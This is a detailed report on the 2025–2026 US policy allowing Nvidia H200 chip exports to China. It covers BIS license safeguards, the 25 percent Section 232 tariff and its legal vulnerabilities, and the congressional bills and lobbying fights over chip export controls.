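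Most of these safeguards depend on what the buyer tells Nvidia, which passes the information to BIS. Under the rule, Nvidia is to "obtain" a description of the buyer's procedures and may verify the cloud conditions through the buyer. BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by any method it saw fit, but its officers can visit a site in China only if the Chinese government cooperates.

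In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters about the cost of gathering the information and about "certification risk". An exporter that signs a false statement can face penalties, so Nvidia has a reason to question its customers closely. But Nvidia also earns money from each sale and cannot see what happens in a customer's data center. BIS predicted that the rule would add only 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application.

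There is some evidence that the vetting was weak. Seyfferth (2026), in *USA genehmigen laut NYT Nvidia-Chips für Firmen mit leeren Büros*, relayed a New York Times report that the United States had cleared H200s for companies with empty offices. An empty office does not prove that the chips were diverted, since a data center is usually elsewhere. But a visit would have raised the question, and a company can easily conceal an empty office in written descriptions of its security and screening.

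### The laboratory test

An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before the chips leave for China. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. Companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo may not control it, and its fee must be its only financial interest in the sale.

The laboratory confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory size are no higher than Nvidia stated. It can test a representative sample, which it chooses itself, instead of every chip. BIS did not say how large the sample should be. If 1 percent of the chips in a large batch exceeded the stated figures, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 would do so about 95 percent of the time.

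Laboratory testing is the easiest safeguard to enforce, because the chips are in the United States and the results are measurements. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. This power matters because exporters choose and pay the laboratories, as companies do with their auditors. If BIS disqualifies a laboratory, the exporters that use it lose case-by-case review until they name another.

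The test would catch a shipment of Blackwell chips labeled as H200s. This is a real concern because the smugglers in the Houston case allegedly relabeled chips in American warehouses. The test is less likely to reveal anything about a genuine H200, a mass-produced chip whose performance is well known. BIS announced that the tests would verify each product's "performance and security", but every measure the regulation names concerns performance. The laboratory also finishes its work before the chips reach the buyer, so it cannot detect later misuse.

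### The objections and BIS's answers

The main objection to the rule, which CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy both raised, was that it could not control what happened to the chips in China. A buyer could meet every condition when it signed and still have to break its promises later if the Chinese military demanded its help.

The license conditions give BIS information that it lacks about smuggled chips, including who has them and where they are supposed to be. A company that hopes to buy more H200s also has a reason to keep its promises, because BIS can refuse the next license or revoke the current one. This threat works better on large companies that want repeated deliveries than on a small intermediary that needs only one shipment, and BIS cannot take back chips that are already running.

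Kessler defended the change in more general terms. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," he said in BIS's statement. The rule itself has a more specific aim, to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The rule was almost certain to meet that aim, since even a full quota of H200s would have left the United States far ahead. But the cap allows that lead to shrink, and the hawks wanted to keep it as large as possible.

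Case-by-case review also depends on how carefully officials do it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. The conditions that depend on the buyer's word take the most time to check. Wanting faster decisions can still be reasonable, because a slow agency can block sales that the president has approved.

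The safeguards are strongest where the evidence is in the United States (the chip's speed, the number of American sales, the names on BIS's lists). They are weakest on who uses the chips in China and for what, the question that worried critics most.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The January rule required Chinese buyers to screen their remote users, while Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

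The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS will review license applications case by case. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media.

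"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 222 B300s. BIS adds together the chips in data centers that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among them. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue.

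The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

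Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes the policy on H200 exports to China, so January's case-by-case review appears to have survived. The review had few exports to cover for the moment, because Nvidia had stopped selling its AI chips to China days earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). For Chinese companies that rented chips abroad, the November rule made the bigger difference. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

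## How the 25 percent share became an import tariff

The January rule did not mention the 25 percent share that Trump had promised the US government. Trump imposed it separately, on 14 January 2026, as a tariff on certain chips entering the United States. An import tariff is an unusual way to collect a share of export sales, but US law leaves little room to charge exporters directly.

### The bans on charging for exports

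The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has read the clause broadly, so that it protects services closely tied to exporting as well as the goods themselves. The Court rejected a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany every shipment, and taxes on marine insurance for export cargoes. But it upheld a tax on the entire net income of a company that was mainly an exporter, because the tax did not single out exports.

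The government may still charge exporters a user fee, meaning a payment for a service it provides. The fee has to roughly match the exporter's use of the service, and a charge based on a percentage of the goods' value rarely does. An official might spend as long on a license for 1,000 chips as on one for 100,000, but a 25 percent charge would be 100 times as high on the larger order.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the license system, also says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. This rules out even a fee that only covers the costs of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

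### The H20 payment

The 15 percent share of H20 revenue that the government expected from August 2025 conflicted most clearly with the ban on license fees. Trump described it as a bargain in which Huang would "pay us as a country something". Dong (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argued in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the share was both a forbidden fee and a tax that Congress had never authorized. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Supreme Court has distinguished between fees that cover the cost of a service and charges that raise general revenue.

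The Export Clause was a weaker objection to the H20 payment because those chips could go straight from Taiwan to China, and some court decisions suggest the clause protects only goods shipped from the United States. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

The H20 payment involved little money, and no court ruled on it before Trump announced the larger one for the H200. The H20 arrangement therefore set only a political precedent, suggesting that chip companies would accept such terms but leaving open whether the government could lawfully set them.

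### Proclamation 11002

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary investigates and finds that the imports threaten national security. Trump had already used it for tariffs on steel, aluminum, cars, copper and lumber. The Commerce Department began investigating semiconductors in April 2025 and sent Trump its report on 22 December, two weeks after his post about the H200.

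Trump responded with Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to the proclamation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found that the United States used about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactured only about 10 percent of the chips it needed. He recommended trade negotiations, an immediate 25 percent tariff on "a very narrow category of semiconductors", and broader tariffs later. Trump imposed the narrow tariff from 15 January, the day the new license rule took effect, and held off on the broader ones.

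The choice of law became important on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many of Trump's other tariffs, does not authorize tariffs. The Court observed that Section 232 does authorize duties.

### The two performance windows

The proclamation's annex describes the chips by their total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth instead of naming them. A chip owes the tariff if both of its figures fall within the same window:

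| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First window | between 14,000 and 17,500 | between 4,500 and 5,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Second window | between 20,800 and 21,100 | between 5,800 and 6,200 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |

The second window is only 300 TPP points wide, so its drafters surely had the MI325X in mind. The White House fact sheet issued with the proclamation, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, gave both chips as examples.

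Nvidia's other main chips fall outside the windows. The H20 is far too slow. The H100 matches the H200's TPP, but its memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second is too low. The B300 is far too fast, so American companies can import Blackwell chips without needing an exemption from this tariff.

The windows also leave gaps. BIS's license rule covers any chip below its two limits, including the H100, so Nvidia could in principle apply to sell H100s to China under case-by-case review and owe nothing under the proclamation. The same would be true of a chip with a TPP of 19,000, which would fall between the windows.

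The tariff applies to covered chips and to products that contain them. As the annex is written, the tariff on a server containing H200s is 25 percent of the whole server's value.

### Exemptions for American users

The tariff does not apply to covered chips that importers bring in for any of these uses in the United States:

- data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI
- repairs and replacements
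- research and development involving the chips
- startups, defined as "emerging growth companies" under securities law
- consumer products outside data centers, such as gaming computers and cars
- civil industry outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the public sector.

The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. To claim an exemption, the importer enters the matching tariff code on the customs declaration. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, noted that the instructions did not specify what proof an importer needs. For other exemptions based on use, customs officials require documents showing what happened to the goods.

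The list of exemptions covers most American buyers, but not all. For example, an established company might put H200s in a 20-megawatt data center to run a commercial chatbot. The data center would be too small for the first exemption, and the company does not clearly fit any of the others. It would owe the tariff unless the commerce secretary added an exemption.

Chips bound for China are not exempt from the tariff, and BIS's rule requires them to enter the United States for testing. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. White & Case concluded that the tariff was unlikely to affect chips that stay in the United States, and Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) reached a similar view.

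Pillsbury also saw a possible way around the tariff. A temporary import bond lets goods enter duty-free for testing if they leave within a set time, and the annex preserves special customs provisions of this kind. Nvidia has nevertheless told investors that its China-bound H200s are subject to the 25 percent tariff. Using the bond would be risky for Nvidia, because the administration expects the money and also decides on the company's next license.

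### From declared value to duty

The importer multiplies the chip's customs value, which it declares on entry, by 25 percent. For an H200 declared at its reported Chinese price of $27,000:

$27,000 × 0.25 = $6,750

The tariff on a shipment of 1,000 such chips would be $6.75 million. The proclamation exempts these chips from the other Section 232 tariffs.

In December Trump had promised 25 percent without saying of what. He later said that the United States was getting 25 percent of the chips "in terms of the dollar value", according to Dong. The tariff is a share of the value at the border, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. It equals 25 percent of sales revenue only if the two are the same. For a chip that sells for $27,000:

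| Declared value | Duty | Duty as a share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | $6,750 | 25 percent |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 18.5 percent |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | 9.3 percent |

The lower values are hypothetical. They could arise if the declared value were based on what Nvidia paid its manufacturers rather than what the Chinese customer paid Nvidia. Nvidia cannot simply pick a low number, because customs officials can challenge it.

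Nvidia would owe a share of revenue only after selling a chip, but it owes the tariff when the chip enters the United States. If Beijing then blocks the delivery, Nvidia cannot get the duty back by sending the chip abroad. The tariff therefore leaves Nvidia with more of the risk of a blocked delivery than the H20 arrangement did.

Nvidia has also had to bear the cost. In its report for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) wrote that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to customers and did not expect to do so. If it declares and sells a chip at $27,000, it keeps $20,250 before its other costs. Dong had thought that Chinese companies would almost certainly pay 25 percent more because they wanted the chips so badly. By the summer, Nvidia was struggling to sell even the H200s it had licenses for, which probably made it harder to raise prices.

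The US government gains less than the full duty because Nvidia counts tariffs as a cost, which lowers its taxable profit. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a duty of $6,750 could reduce Nvidia's income tax by about $1,400. State governments could also lose some corporate tax.

### Is it an export tax in substance?

The case for the tariff under the Export Clause starts with the fact that customs collects it when chips enter the United States, under a law about imports. The tariff also doesn't apply to exactly the same chips that go to China. The company with the 20-megawatt data center would pay it even though its H200s stayed in the United States, while Nvidia would pay nothing on H200s that it made in the United States and exported. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters could use such mismatches to argue that the tariff is a real import duty that encourages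 companies to make chips in America.

Critics answer that courts judge a tax by how it works in practice, whatever it is called. Nvidia flies H200s from Taiwan to the United States on their way to China only because BIS requires it. If two identical H200s arrived on the same plane, one going to a huge data center in Texas would owe nothing, while one going to a laboratory and then to Shenzhen would owe $6,750. The Supreme Court allows general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, but not taxes on goods "because of their intended exportation", and the charge on the second chip fairly fits that description.

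The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The mismatches are real but small, since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the exemptions cover nearly every American buyer. The administration also strengthened the objection by sending the chips through the United States. This gave it an import to tax, but it also means that H200s are exported to China from the United States, which the H20s did not have to be. A user-fee defense looks weak as well, because the charge depends on the chips' value, not on what it costs the government to review a license.

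The ban on license fees raises a similar question about form and substance. BIS itself charges nothing, and its license rule does not require the payment. Defenders can say that a customs duty under another law is not a fee "in connection with" a license. But Congress worded the ban broadly, and Trump announced the payment and the permission together. The duty and the license rule also took effect on the same day for nearly the same chips. Dong argued that the administration had merely moved collection from the licensing desk to customs. The Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting the ban, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

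The government has a stronger case that Section 232 allows tariffs. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the law let the president charge fees on imports, and *Learning Resources* again treated the law as a source of authority for duties. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232, although a 2024 decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, may have weakened the case for that deference.

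It is less clear that this tariff "adjusts" imports to protect national security. Lutnick's findings concerned America's dependence on foreign chips, and a tax on chips that are only passing through does little to reduce that dependence. It would also be strange for BIS to require these imports if the aim were to reduce them. *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, said that using Section 232 to carry out Trump's December promise would be a "novel use" of the law. Lutnick's full report might answer some of these doubts, but the Commerce Department did not appear to have published it as of late March.

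Congress could settle the disputes over Section 232 and license fees by amending the two laws, but it could not authorize a tax that violates the Export Clause.

### Who could sue

Nvidia pays the tariff, so it would normally be the obvious company to challenge it. But if Nvidia won, the government could respond by refusing the licenses, and 75 percent of a sale is worth more to Nvidia than no sale. AMD is in the same position.

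Other plaintiffs would need standing, which means showing a court that the payment harms them and that a ruling could repair the harm. Dong proposed many, including Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers that face new competition, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American AI developers whose Chinese rivals get more computing power, and American buyers whose orders might take longer. Most of them would be suing over harm from the licenses, so they would have to argue that the government would not have granted the licenses without the money. Trump's remarks support that argument. But a judge could cancel the tariff and leave the licenses in force, and Huawei would then still have to compete with Nvidia, whose costs would be lower.

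States that tax Nvidia's profits may have a simpler claim. The tariff reduces those profits, so a state could argue that it had lost specific tax revenue. Canceling the tariff would restore that revenue whether or not the licenses stayed in effect. The amount would depend on each state's tax formula and on how many chips Nvidia sold.

The Export Control Reform Act also makes it harder to sue BIS over its conduct, because it shields the agency from ordinary judicial review. Courts can still step in when an agency breaks a clear prohibition, and Dong thought the fee ban qualified. The plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not point to such a specific command. Plaintiffs can also still bring constitutional claims.

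In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, claiming that the government cannot legally require payments for export licenses. The Congressional Research Service reported in March that they had asked for company records and had not asked the court to cancel the arrangement. The tariff would therefore remain in place even if they won.

### How much money the tariff raised

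Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much the tariff raises. AsiaOne reported that H200 exports were still minimal in mid-July 2026. Nvidia said Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data center revenue for the quarter ending 26 July. Even if all of those chips were H200s declared at their full sale price, the 25 percent duty would have been under $223 million.

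Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). On the same assumptions, the duty on those chips would be $600 million, bringing the two-quarter total to at most about $820 million. The duty on a million H200s would have been $6.75 billion.

These estimates are based on sales, not customs receipts. They would be too high if Nvidia declared less than the sale price, and too low if it imported many chips that it had not yet sold.

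## What Congress tried to do

Trump did not need Congress's approval to let Nvidia sell the H200, because US export law leaves license decisions to officials who serve under the president. Members who objected had to pass a new law to stop the sales. They proposed several bills, but none had taken effect by early December 2026. Congressional leaders had by then agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defense bill.

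### The first reactions

On 4 December 2025, four days before Trump's post, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act to keep the administration from loosening the export limits. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) also lists the Republicans Tom Cotton and David McCormick and the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim as original sponsors. Kim said Congress "must step up to bolster America's export control regime" in a statement released by the Office of Senator Ricketts (2025).

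After the announcement, Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators challenged the administration in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The main Republican response in the House was the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced on 18 December by Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the bill as a call for the kind of oversight Congress has over arms sales. All six original cosponsors were Republicans, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China.

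On the same day, House Democrats introduced their own bill, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025). Its sponsors included Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California and Joaquin Castro of Texas. The two parties agreed that Congress should act but started with separate bills.

The most vocal Republican defenders of Trump's policy seem to have been outside Congress. When Mast's committee voted on his bill in January 2026, only two members opposed it and one voted "present". In the Senate, the president benefited more from caution than from open support. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, first signaled support for tighter chip bills in December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico.

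### Freezing the limits, serving Americans first, tracking the chips

The four main bills would have affected an H200 license in very different ways.

| Bill | Effect on a license to sell H200s to China | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE CHIPS Act | Commerce must refuse it for at least 30 months | No committee vote by February 2026; not in the planned defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Nvidia must certify that American buyers have priority | Passed the Senate in 2025; negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill |
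| Chip Security Act | The chips' location or inventory needs monitoring after export | Leaders agreed to include it in the defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress gets 30 days' notice and a chance to block it | House committee approved it 42 to 2; leaders agreed to include it in the defense bill |

The SAFE CHIPS Act was the simplest and strictest bill. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licenses to sell buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea any AI chip more advanced than those they could already get. For China that meant anything above the H20, so the bill would have turned the presumption of denial for the H200 into a flat ban. The department could have changed the limits after 30 months, but would have had to brief Congress a month before a change took effect, The Jerusalem Post reported. If the bill had become law in January 2026, the ban would have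 lasted until at least July 2028, about six months before the end of Trump's term.

BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, listed ten sponsors for the bill by February 2026, five from each party. The last action it recorded was the bill's referral to Scott's committee the day it was introduced.

The GAIN AI Act predated the H200 decision. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it with Warren, Cotton, McCormick, Coons and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required companies seeking to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern to certify that American buyers had priority for them.

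The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later put a similar condition into its January rule. Like that condition, the act would have been easy to meet for H200s that Nvidia already had in stock. BIS can remove its condition by issuing another rule, but only Congress could have repealed the GAIN AI Act.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips stay traceable abroad, through either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with an assessment of which technical methods could reliably verify what has happened to a chip.

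In one method engineers have proposed, the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This check could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was running in China. It would be less useful for a licensed H200, which is supposed to be in China. It might show that the buyer had moved the chip to another city, but not that the buyer had rented it to the military.

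### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

Mast's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), made all advanced chips subject to congressional review. The version his committee approved on 21 January 2026 also banned the best ones. Banks introduced a Senate bill on 30 April with Warren as his main partner. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation, lists Cotton, Ricketts, Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto as the other original sponsors.

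The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) defines two classes of chips. "Covered" chips include any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 or a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. BIS may license them after notifying Congress. "Restricted" chips include those with a TPP of at least 21,000, and BIS must refuse to license them.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment |
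|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | review by Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | review by Congress |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | review by Congress |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 8,000 | banned |

BIS set the same threshold of 21,000 in its January rule. The sponsors therefore accepted that the H200 could be sold to China under some conditions, and focused on who would have a say in each sale.

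The proposed rules are stricter for future products. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 is enough to ban any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026. This is meant to stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. But the ban on new chips depends only on processing power and performance density, so a new chip with low processing power and very fast memory, like the H20, would still be eligible for a license after review.

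The bill would also let American cloud companies that meet security and ownership standards install advanced chips in most other countries without a separate license, provided they keep control of the chips.

### From application to license

If the bill became law, Nvidia would lose any license it had to sell H200s to Chinese companies such as Tencent, because the bill cancels existing licenses for covered chips. BIS would then have to refuse every new application until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. Mast's original text set no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would depend on how quickly the administration submitted it.

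After the freeze, the sale would go through these steps:

1. Nvidia applies to BIS, and the departments review the application as they do now.
2. If BIS wants to approve it, it sends the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days beforehand. It names the buyer and gives the number of chips and the license conditions.
3. BIS certifies that the sale meets several tests and attaches the analysis behind each certification.
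4. The committees study the sale while BIS waits. Under the Senate text, the wait is 60 days if BIS sends the papers between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess.
5. Any member who objects can introduce a joint resolution to prohibit the sale.
6. If Congress does not enact the resolution in time, BIS may issue the license.

The certifications in the third step could be a bigger obstacle than the vote. BIS would have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities and never will. The Senate text adds that the US government must have no information to the contrary. The Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so an official would struggle to honestly certify a sale to it.

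BIS must also certify that the license will not harm the US advantage over China in total installed computing power. A literal reading would rule out any large sale, since every H200 that goes to China narrows that advantage slightly. Officials would presumably read the requirement more loosely, and a court that disagreed might not get the chance to overrule them, because the Export Control Reform Act shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits.

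### What a veto would mean

A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and then goes to the president, who can veto it. Normally, that president's own officials would be the ones who wanted to approve the sale. To override a veto, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

Mast's original text also gives Congress little time, because it blocks a license only if Congress enacts the resolution within 30 days of BIS sending the papers. If BIS sent them on 1 March 2027, it could issue the license on 31 March. The president may take ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto a resolution, so both chambers would have to pass it by about 18 March to be sure of having time to override a veto.

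Under the text, the resolution would follow the Senate's procedure for arms sales, which lets senators force a vote even if a committee does not act. In the House, it would get priority only after the committee had reported it, so a committee chair who supported a sale could hold the resolution back.

The arms sale law shows how hard it is to win such a vote. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, none of which ultimately blocked a sale. He argues that Congress's real influence comes earlier, when the State Department informally tells the committees about planned sales. If a committee leader objects, the department generally does not proceed until they have settled the matter. But this is a custom the State Department adopted, and the Commerce Department might not follow it.

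Under the bill's formal notice requirement, the committees would have learned each buyer's name a month before BIS issued the license. Instead, Congress first saw a detailed account of the H200 approvals in license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, when many of those approvals were months old.

### The campaign against the bills

In 2025, the Senate passed a chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, as part of its defense bill. Khawam recounts that the White House and Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep it out of the final version, before Trump announced the H200 decision.

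Opponents next attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared a social media post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority, and added "Correct." A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, posted similar criticism within two days of one another. Some claimed that the bill would let House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries approve chip sales to China. Two of the posts contained the same misspelling of "AI", with a lowercase L in place of the I, which suggests that the writers had copied from the same source.

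The website Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. It did not establish who paid for this one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the bill, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the posts. Mast still blamed the company, writing that Huang and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. He offered to debate Huang "anytime, anywhere".

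The claim about Jeffries was wrong. The bill would let Congress block a license that the administration wanted to grant, but it would not let Jeffries or any other member grant one. Sacks's objection is more serious, because the bill would limit what the president can do. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports only because Congress has passed laws letting them do so. Khawam points to a close precedent in the defense bill for fiscal year 1999, which took control over commercial satellite exports away from the Commerce Department because of concerns about technology reaching China.

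The technology industry was divided. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam notes that AI developers also have a commercial interest in the issue, because their Chinese competitors would use the chips.

Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 despite pushback from Sacks, which Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) had reported that day. The pushback seems to have changed few minds on the committee. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that the approved text would have banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years.

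### The 2026 defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures to it that might not get a vote on their own. In late June 2026, Mast offered the AI OVERWATCH Act as an amendment to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By mid-July, Banks had secured its place in the Senate version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected to including this and two other chip measures, calling the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

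By October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the two bills. The House and Senate still had to agree on one text. The GAIN AI Act had failed at that stage a year earlier.

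Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat that success. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were asking the administration to get the chip provisions removed or softened. Warren warned that company profits might override national security. That month she, Schumer and Kim held a press conference to pressure Trump over his meeting with Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, sided with the companies in the conservative outlet Townhall. His article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged Congress to pass the defense bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry.

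This time the companies appear to have failed. On 3 December, Scott agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. Scott's was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, Faisal explained. The ban on Blackwell-class chips had shrunk from two years to at least 18 months. For less advanced chips such as the H200, Congress would get its 30 days to block a license. The package also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, which BIS had restricted by rule two weeks earlier.

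Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Senators asked about smuggled chips and about his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed who was suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang apologized for his conduct but said he did not believe she was a Chinese agent, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He also admitted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

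At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists in this town" to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, and asked how Huang could now say he supported it. Nvidia had already moved closer to the sponsors' position on one point, announcing on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which can support US government audits.

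The scandal may have made it easier for Scott to endorse the bills, but it does not fully explain the change. The AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the Senate's defense bill since July, and House and Senate leaders had agreed to the package before Scott did.

As of 4 December, Congress had not published or voted on the final defense bill, which Bloomberg expected within days. Including the chip measures in it would make them harder to veto, since Trump would have to reject the whole bill. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

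### Why the sales went ahead

Trump's opponents acted more slowly than his officials. The January rule took effect six days before Mast's committee voted. BIS granted all the approvals in the House committee's records between December 2025 and May 2026, before Mast offered his amendment to the defense bill in June. The GAIN AI Act was the only chip bill that came close to passing in 2025, and when negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill, the next one was a year away.

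The 42 committee members who voted yes agreed only that Congress should have a right to review H200 sales, and a president determined to allow the sales could probably still have done so after a review. The SAFE CHIPS Act would have stopped the sales outright, but its ten supporters in the Senate were far short of the 67 needed to override a veto, and Scott's committee had not voted on the bill by February.

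Many Republicans could also be tough on China without confronting Trump. Scott's opening statement focused on smuggling, middlemen in other countries and remote access (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", but he did not mention the licenses that Trump's own officials had granted. Warren, who spoke next, asked why "our government let him do that" and accused Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" of selling out. But Republicans on the committee showed some willingness to question the administration. The committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026).

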